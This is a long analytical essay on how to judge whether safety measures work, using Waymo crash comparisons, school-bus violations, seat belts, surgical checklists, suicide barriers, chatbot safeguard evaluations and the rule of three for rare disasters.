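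To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-recorded crashes in the counties where its cars operate and official estimates of how far people drive there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so comparing its rate with the rate of crashes would make its cars look twice as dangerous as equally good human drivers.

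Two further adjustments raise the human rate. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a national estimate, so Waymo scales up the injury benchmark to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense districts with more crashes.

### An independent count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To avoid estimating how many crashes people fail to report, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles from several companies. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes,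 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%.

The cities differ far more than the total suggests. In this table, the ranges again follow from the number of Waymo crashes.

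| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin figure means almost nothing, because Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there. The small reduction in San Francisco might mean that Waymo's cars cope less well with its streets, but Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that it may reflect differences in which crashes reach the police. The injury figures support this explanation, because the gap between the cities nearly disappears when only crashes with injuries count. Waymo's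 rate is then 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 81% lower in Phoenix and 77% lower in Los Angeles, though these figures rest on just 14 crashes in all.

Pooling the cities made little difference to the total, even though Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix while many of the human miles came from Los Angeles. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes instead of 64, a reduction of 67%.

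The study provides much less evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, the most vulnerable people on the road. It includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, with a range from 62% lower to 269% higher.

The study by Teoh and colleagues was partly independent of Waymo. They chose their own method and judged the crashes themselves, but Waymo supplied the mileage and many of the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. They could not have studied Waymo's competitors in the same way, because no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

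### Objections and replies

The adjustment for unreported crashes makes human drivers look worse, and Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit every city. But dropping the adjustment, which would wrongly assume that every crash is reported, would only lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%.

The adjustment for location matters more. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS injury rate for humans almost exactly matches Waymo's benchmark once we scale it up for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, the scaled IIHS rate is 1.9 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. The two figures cover different years and areas: the IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive. Central San Francisco is probably more dangerous than its suburbs, so it makes sense for Waymo's benchmark to be somewhat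 higher. But San Francisco accounts for nearly 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. With a benchmark of 1.9 there, the reduction across all cities would fall from 82% to about 71%. That is still a large reduction, but the gap between the two San Francisco figures is big enough to deserve an outside check.

Another objection is that many Waymos are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no occupants. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was in the car. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Its airbag figures improve about as much as its injury figures. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they probably explain a little of it.

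Both comparisons leave out freeways, but the remaining roads may still differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Without knowing how many miles Waymo and human drivers each drove on such roads, we can't tell how much this difference helped Waymo. The company says that matching locations accounts for many such differences, but admits that it can't adjust for the time of day. The results also don't cover snow, since Waymo's cities hardly get any.

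Critics can also object that Waymo chose which outcomes to display. At 7.1 million miles, its rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% lower, compared with 80% for injuries. Waymo argues that serious crashes matter most and are recorded more reliably. It also publishes its data, including comparisons for minor crashes, so that others can check its results. The IIHS study is the best reply to this objection, because it used a broader outcome that Waymo did not choose and still found a 68% reduction.

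Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and it counts them among the serious injuries. Human drivers have so few fatal crashes per mile that even hundreds of millions of miles are not enough for a separate comparison.

Another problem, raised in Streetsblog's headline, is that the average human driver is a very low standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Teoh and colleagues make the same point and add that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo answers that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Insurance claims offer a partial test. According to a study Waymo cites, over 25 million miles its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people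 driving recent models, though drivers of newer cars aren't necessarily sober.

Waymo's crash statistics and its Santa Monica statement compare its cars with different human drivers. The statistics show that the cars do much better than people as they actually drive, but they can't show that the cars do better than an attentive driver. The statement does make that comparison, but it relies on a model of one crash, which can't show how often a Waymo car or an attentive driver would get into such a situation.

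### The school buses

In American states, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. After a television station showed a video, NHTSA opened an investigation based on that one report, reasoning that cars covering two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

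The school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its bus cameras and found more cases of Waymo's self-driving vehicles passing its school buses. None of its bus drivers had reported these cases, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had counted 19, including one in which a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had six cases.

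Waymo's cars hit nobody when they passed these buses, so none of these events appears in the company's crash rates. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, still cited crash rates in his response. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), he says the company is proud of having twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but concedes that its cars should have behaved better around buses.

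Investigating the cases revealed a specific fault, which Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and later filed a recall.

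A single case can reveal more about these cars than about human drivers. If one person drives past a school bus, we learn little about other people, but every car in Waymo's fleet was running the faulty software. For the same reason, one repair could reach all of them.

According to the recall report, Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while looking into an increased rate of cars passing school buses. Rates that count the right events can therefore expose a defect like this, as individual cases can. Kusano and colleagues had warned in 2022 that good overall performance could conceal "concerning performance at single scenario levels", so they scored groups of similar situations separately.

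The fault also can't explain every case. Atlanta's six cases go back to May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), several months before the faulty release. On January 12, 2026, two months after the repair, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that six vehicles passed that bus, so five of them were not Waymo's.

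### Are people any better at stopping for buses?

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district had sent out more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. That total can't be compared directly with Waymo's 19 violations, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos.

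School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* calculates violations per vehicle instead of per mile. Over about seven months, it counts 25 violations by roughly 100 Waymos, or one for every four cars, compared with one for every 263 other vehicles in the Austin area, and concludes that Waymo's rate was 65 times higher. But robotaxis operate all day while most private cars are parked for most of it, so this comparison overstates the difference per mile.

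The difference is much smaller per mile. The magazine's figures imply about 8,000 human violations, and the IIHS mileage data suggest that people drove about 5.5 billion miles on the area's ordinary roads in seven months. That is about 1.5 violations per million miles. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, nearly all of them since the start of 2025. If a third to a half of those miles fell within the seven months, its rate was about 2.4 to 3.6 violations per million miles, or roughly twice the human rate. This is a crude estimate, and the best denominator would be the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

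Peña said in December 2025 that the update had made Waymo's cars better than human drivers at this. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

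Neither fact settles whether the repair worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and a year has passed since the repair. If there were 20 violations in those two months and 21 in the following year, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 80%. A period without citations is weaker evidence than it sounds when it includes the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if the bus has a camera or an officer is watching. Waymo's cars record what is around them, so the company could count the stopped school buses its cars met before and after the repair, and how many they passed.

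## Trials, comparisons and follow-up studies of safety measures

A simple before-and-after study would count the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed before and after the repair. The months before the repair would stand in for what the cars would have done without it. Every study of a safety measure needs a stand-in for the counterfactual. Researchers have used the person in the next seat of the same car, the same hospital a few months earlier, and people whom a computer picked at random.

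### Seat belts and the person in the next seat

Comparisons of how often belted and unbelted drivers died overstated how many lives seat belts saved, because people who wore belts also drove more carefully and had milder crashes. The physicist Leonard Evans rejected this method. In *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used*, Evans (1991) notes that simple calculations had led to claims that belts prevented as many as 90% of deaths.

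In 1986 Evans published a method called double-pair comparison. It uses only cars that had both a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died, and uses the passenger's outcome to gauge how severe the crash was. *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants* (Kahane, 2000) works through an example with American crashes from 1977 to 1985.

| Who wore a belt | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Drivers killed per passenger killed |
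|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Driver only | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Passenger only | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Both | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

In the first two rows, where the passenger is unbelted, unbelted drivers died about as often as their passengers, and belted drivers about half as often. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk by 1 − 0.489/0.983, or 50.3%. In the last two rows, where the passenger is belted, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.826/1.655, or 50.1%.

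Differences in crash severity cancel out. If belted drivers have crashes that are half as deadly, half as many drivers and half as many of their passengers die, so the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths stays the same. Using drivers as the comparison for passengers gives a reduction of about 41% for passengers. Evans's own estimates, from slightly earlier crashes, were 42% for drivers and 39% for passengers, each plus or minus about four percentage points.

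The method still depends on knowing who wore a belt. A survivor who climbs out before the police arrive can claim to have worn one, and belt laws, which began to take effect in American states with New York's in December 1984, gave people a reason to lie. Kahane shows how much false claims can inflate the estimate. Suppose 20 of 100 unbelted people die and 11 of 100 belted people do, a true reduction of 45%. If 15 of the unbelted survivors say they were belted, the records will show 20 deaths among 85 people recorded as unbelted and 11 among 115 recorded as belted, an apparent reduction of 59%. Estimates from real crashes rose in the same way, to 55% for crashes from 1982 to 1987, though nobody had a good reason to think that belts had improved so much.

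NHTSA kept its older estimate of 45% and scaled down results from later data. Many years later, records of belt use could be checked against data from the cars, because newer models record whether the driver's belt was buckled. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, compared 7,786 of these recordings with investigators' records and confirmed that those records had overstated belt use, especially among drivers with little or no injury. Too few fatal crashes had recordings to produce a new estimate of lives saved.

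A different kind of study also supports the 45% estimate. When 11 countries and Canadian provinces made belts compulsory, the rise in belt use and the fall in deaths implied an average reduction of 47%. The individual figures varied a lot because the economy was also changing how much people drove. But the two kinds of study are open to different errors. Drivers lying about their belts can't easily explain a fall in total deaths. A recession could contribute to that fall, but it can't explain why belted drivers outlive the passengers beside them.

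### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, tested a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team stops three times to confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and allergies. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009) that deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

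The study compared each hospital with itself a few months earlier, so the measured effect of the checklist includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. The staff knew that researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when they are being watched. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms, but the study did not use the other rooms as a comparison. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance.

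A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%.

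The checklist may still have had an effect. The odds of death fell by about 9%, with a 95% range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the whole fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in those three months, which is a lot for a two-minute exercise. But the range excludes a fall close to the halving found in the first study.

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He said the study was too small to detect a modest benefit, since many of the operations carried almost no risk of death (a fifth were on eyes). He also thought three months was too soon to look for an effect, and that many teams were probably not using the checklist at all. British hospitals had reported nearly universal use too, but observers there found that teams followed the critical steps in only 9% of cases.

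Gawande is right that the Ontario study could have missed a modest benefit. But the results were similar for riskier operations: among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, about the same proportional drop as among all patients. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results when they compared longer periods. The objection about actual use is the strongest of the three, but it partly shifts the question to what happens when a team uses the checklist properly, which is what a surgeon wants to know. Ontario's figures are good evidence for a health minister, who wants to know what happens when the government orders hospitals to use it, including those that will only tick the boxes.

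Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* makes a weaker argument for the checklist. It takes the p-value of 0.07 for the fall in deaths to mean that we can be 93% confident that 70 people died because surgeons had not used the checklist. A p-value of 0.07 actually means that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time. A p-value also can't show that the checklist, rather than some other change, caused the difference.

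The same article describes a Canadian head of surgery whose hospitals had four operations on the wrong side of the body in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of all four falling in the first year would be 1 in 16. But many hospitals adopted checklists, and one with no improvement would have had little reason to get in touch. The surgeon was told to wait and consider publishing if the number was still zero.

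Several studies found large benefits among the hospitals or teams that used the checklist most fully. In the debate *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick call the checklist's success "a triumph of selection bias". In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but the programme had no detectable effect on deaths across the state. Hospitals that finish a demanding programme may well have been improving anyway.

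After a Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die than earlier patients had been. But patients whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds of dying than those earlier patients. Skipping a checklist can hardly be more dangerous than never having had one, so teams probably skipped it most often when a patient was already in serious trouble.

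In defence of the surgical safety checklist, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande cite Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such fall, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. This evidence is much better than a before-and-after comparison alone, but it can't isolate the checklist's contribution because the programme included other measures.

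*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, a few weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, each specialty serves as a comparison until it starts using the checklist, and all of them eventually use it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance.

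Urbach and Dimick object that the trial left out operations in which the team had not completed the checklist, which could bring back the Dutch problem. When Haugen and colleagues included these operations, the fall in complications shrank only slightly, from 8.4 percentage points to 7.5. I am more worried that there were only five groups to randomise. Orthopaedic patients accounted for 33% of operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but randomisation is meant to reduce the need for such adjustment.

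I think the checklist probably reduces complications where teams really use it, but the claim that it halves deaths rests mostly on the first study.

### Infections that were already falling

Defenders of the surgical checklist often point to an earlier success in Michigan. Doctors in intensive care deliver drugs through catheters in large veins, and bacteria can get into the blood along them. Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor, led a programme to prevent these infections. It included a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*.

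England then tried to repeat this in more than 200 intensive care units. Infection Control Today reported that infections had fallen by more than 60%, to a rate as low as Michigan's, and quoted the clinical lead, Julian Bion, calling the outcome "a very impressive result". In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days.

But the English units joined in stages, so *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) could also report what happened in units that were still waiting. Infections were already falling in those units, and they fell no faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did not target them. Much of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals had been under heavy pressure for years to reduce infections. A comparison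 of only the first and last figures would have suggested that the programme had repeated Michigan's success.

The programme's supporters can reply that the waiting units knew the programme was coming and may have started early. If so, the comparison understates the benefit. A randomised trial in 45 American intensive care units, which Jill Marsteller and colleagues published in 2012, supports them. Infections fell by about 70% in units that had started the programme and by about 20% in units that had not. The first group happened to begin with a higher rate, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

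I think the programme works, but the English before-and-after figures exaggerate how much it added there. English units started with about half Michigan's original infection rate, and many were presumably already doing much of what the programme taught.

### Following the people who were stopped

To measure displacement, researchers have to keep following people or places after the safeguard has acted. The best-known study of this kind concerns suicide.

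In 1978 Richard Seiden, a psychologist at Berkeley, traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. He found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, although many people assumed that someone who is stopped will find another way.

Seiden's follow-up is strong evidence that most of the 515 people who were stopped did not go on to die by suicide. It is harder to tell how many lives the interventions saved, because Seiden had no group of similar people whom nobody stopped. About 31 of the 515 later died by suicide or other unnatural causes. If half of the 515, or about 258 people, would have died that day, the interventions had a lasting benefit for at least 227 people, even if all 31 were among the 258. If only 6%, or about 31 people, would have died that day, the same follow-up would be compatible with no lasting benefit.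 That seems far too low for people whom officers had to pull back from the railing. But those who hesitated long enough to be reached may have been less determined than those who died.

Studies of bridge barriers count deaths before and after construction, both at the site and nearby. Jane Pirkis and colleagues pooled nine such studies in 2013. Suicides by jumping fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at other sites in the same area. Across all these sites, they fell by 28%.

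These percentages are consistent if slightly more than half of the deaths originally happened at the protected sites. Of every 100 deaths, the 55 at those sites would fall to about 8, and the 45 elsewhere would rise to about 65. The barriers would then have prevented about 47 deaths at the protected sites, and about 20 deaths, less than half that number, would have moved elsewhere. The pooled figures cover only deaths by jumping, so they can't show whether some people turned to other methods.

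The answer can also depend on how long researchers wait. Toronto finished a barrier on its Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. In 2010 Mark Sinyor and Anthony Levitt reported that suicides there had fallen from about nine a year to none, but that the number of suicides by jumping in the whole city had hardly changed, which looked like complete displacement. In 2017 Sinyor and colleagues, using eleven years of data after the barrier instead of four, found that suicides from the city's bridges had fallen overall, with no lasting increase at other bridges. They suspected that news coverage of the barrier had contributed to deaths elsewhere in the early years.

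Nobody has published a comparable follow-up of people whom a chatbot refused to help with something dangerous.

### Fewer bad replies and fewer harmed people

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed how ChatGPT replies to users in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts. It first defined what a good reply should do, such as pointing a suicidal user to a crisis line. Experts then compared more than 1,800 replies that different models gave in difficult conversations. They judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies in such conversations had fallen by 65% in actual use. On an automated test, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%.

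The comparison between models is fair in an important respect, because a company can give both models the same conversation. This is as close as anyone gets to seeing both potential outcomes. But the comparison measures the models' replies. Whether fewer users hurt themselves depends on what they do after reading a reply, and OpenAI published no figures on that.

A 65% fall in bad replies could go with a much larger or smaller fall in harm. Suppose that out of 100 bad replies, 90 are merely clumsy and ten would push somebody towards suicide. Removing 65 clumsy replies would achieve the 65% fall without helping anyone in danger, while removing only the ten dangerous replies would reduce bad replies by just 10%. Users may also dislike the new replies and move to a chatbot with no such training. Experts don't always agree on what a good reply is, either. OpenAI reported that its own experts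 agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The measurement is still useful. A chatbot reply that encourages someone to die is a failure whether or not the person dies, so counting and reducing such replies is sensible. I also think better replies probably help some people, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide.

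These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, because people may know things about their own state of mind that no trial can measure. But suicidal thoughts often pass, and people who were talking to Replika when theirs passed will tend to give it some credit. The survey also has survivorship bias, because anyone Replika had made worse was less likely to be alive and still using it.

Controlled trials show how much people improve without a chatbot. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. So more than two-fifths of the users' improvement would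 probably have happened anyway, but the remaining 3.5 points are a substantial benefit.

However, the trial can't confirm what the Replika users said. Therabot is a different product, the researchers monitored its conversations for safety, and 210 people are far too few to detect an effect on suicide. The trial also compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easier to outperform than support from a friend or a therapist.

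### What does an AI add to a search engine?

A trial can also show the most a safeguard could achieve, even before anyone tests the safeguard. For example, AI companies train their models to refuse help with biological weapons. If a trial shows that a model gives novices no more help than the internet does, refusing to help them would prevent very little.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

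Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.6).

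This trial is far better evidence about the risk than a model's score on a written biology exam, because it includes the hands-on work. It suggests that in mid-2025, refusing to help such novices would have prevented few of them from completing the work. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. Based on the numbers who finished, AI's true effect on the success rate could be anywhere from a drop of about nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a rise of six would nearly double the rate.

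The result is also weak evidence about people with scientific training, who might get stuck at different points. It applies to the models of mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so a company that cited this trial today to argue that its filters are unnecessary would be using an outdated figure.

### Randomised tests of safeguards in use

Companies routinely run randomised experiments on their products, usually to see which version people use more. Only a few experiments on safeguards have been published.

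Koko, an online peer-support service, used machine learning to detect posts from people in crisis and sent them details of crisis services. In a trial that Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported in 2019, some of these people were randomly chosen to also get a short automated exchange about what was putting them off calling. A few hours later, they were 23% more likely than the others to say they had used a crisis service. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and the trial measured reported use of services rather than safety, but it came closer than most to measuring a safeguard's effect on the people it was meant to protect.

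Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when software flagged a draft tweet as offensive. Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico found that users in the group with prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those in a randomly chosen control group. Some of the drop came from users writing fewer offensive tweets later, which a count of deleted drafts would have missed.

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak to ChatGPT and to discuss different topics, then measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. The trial tested product features rather than a safeguard, but a trial of a safeguard could use the same design.

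I know of no published trial that randomly switched a safeguard on or off in a widely used chatbot and then counted harm to people. No company has published a randomised trial of police referrals either. Companies mostly publish how often a model or filter gives the right response in a test.

### Why there are so few trials, and what they miss

The most common objection to these trials is that withholding protection from anyone would be wrong. That is a good reason not to run a trial if we already know that the safeguard does more good than harm. Often we don't know this, and giving people the safeguard outside a trial then exposes them to an unproven measure without teaching us much about its effects. A stepped-wedge trial like the Norwegian one avoids much of this problem. Companies usually release new models gradually, so they could choose at random who gets a safer version first and compare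 the groups without slowing the overall release. For police referrals, a company could always report the most alarming cases and randomise only those on which its reviewers disagree.

Rare harms are a harder problem for trials. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that cut this rate by a fifth, a trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI doesn't know which of them have died. Finding out would mean linking their accounts to death records, which many people would reasonably object to. A trial among people at high risk could be much smaller, but identifying them raises the same privacy concerns.

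Researchers therefore often measure something more common that they expect to accompany the harm. This can work, but it has sometimes been badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large American trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

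A measure of practice may also improve while the harm stays about the same. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, which pooled data on more than 160,000 mothers and newborns in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, found that good practice rose by 24 percentage points with a childbirth checklist, but found no difference in deaths in the full sample. There were fewer stillbirths where observers saw staff using the checklist, but that comparison has the same weakness as the Dutch one. OpenAI's count of bad replies also measures practice rather than harm.

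Even a well-randomised trial can give the wrong result if the safeguard affects people in the comparison group. In an Indian trial, 700 patients had surgery either with or without a checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, points out that the treating teams knew about the trial, so their habits could have carried over to patients without the checklist. Such carry-over makes a safeguard look less effective than it is, while displacement makes it look more effective. For example, if half of a city's bridges got barriers and some people went to the other half instead, the deaths there would make the barriers look better than they are. Randomising whole hospitals or cities reduces both problems but leaves fewer units to compare.

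A result from one place may not hold in another. Seat belts do much the same thing in every car of a given type, because their effect depends mainly on physics. The effect of a surgical checklist depends on whether the surgeon listens to the nurse, and the effect of a police referral depends on what the local police do with it. Results for AI safeguards can also go out of date, because the models and the people trying to get round the safeguards keep changing. A company could deal with this by keeping a trial running. Each time it changed a safeguard, it could leave a small, randomly chosen share of users on the previous version, as long as that version was not known to be dangerous, and publish the difference in results.

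## Disasters too rare to count

Keeping some users on the previous version of a safeguard can show whether the new version is better, but only if both groups suffer enough harm to compare. Some disasters are too rare for this. No American commercial reactor has melted its fuel since Three Mile Island in 1979, so nobody can judge a safeguard introduced since then by whether meltdowns became less common.

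### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a harm has not occurred in n trials. The risk per trial, p, could still be above zero. The chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. By convention, the 95% upper limit on the risk is the largest p that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 2.996. Rounding this up to 3 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

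A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, because a surgeon with that rate would have no deaths in 300 operations 22% of the time.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For 3/n to be that low, n has to be about 275 million miles driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

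That only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with 20% fewer deaths would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being shown to be better. A car with 5% fewer deaths would have to drive 215 billion miles. The distances are this long because the assumed improvements are small. A car that prevented 80% of deaths could probably be shown to be better than human drivers within about 600 million miles.

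Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that no company could collect this evidence before releasing its cars. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by mid-2026, but largely by running a taxi service, so the public shared the risk while Waymo collected the evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Suppose a company replaces its software after 275 million miles without a death. The new version has driven no miles, so the rule of three sets no limit on its risk. The old record is still relevant if the two versions behave alike, but the company needs other evidence for that, such as simulations or a review of the changed code. A new software release introduced the fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. If there is even a 1% chance that an update makes the cars a hundred times more dangerous, the expected number of deaths roughly doubles, however far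 the old version drove.

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a long record without a catastrophe mostly describes models that few people still use.

### How close did the plant come?

Engineers can also study events that went part of the way to a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this systematically since Three Mile Island, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. A precursor is an event with at least about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in damage to the reactor core.

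Power companies have to report certain failures, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as posing little danger. For each of the others, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant involved, which includes the chances that its pumps, valves, generators and operators will fail. The analyst enters whatever went wrong as certain. Equipment that worked on the day keeps its usual chance of failing, because its success may have been luck. The calculation gives the chance that the core would have been damaged because enough of the remaining barriers failed too.

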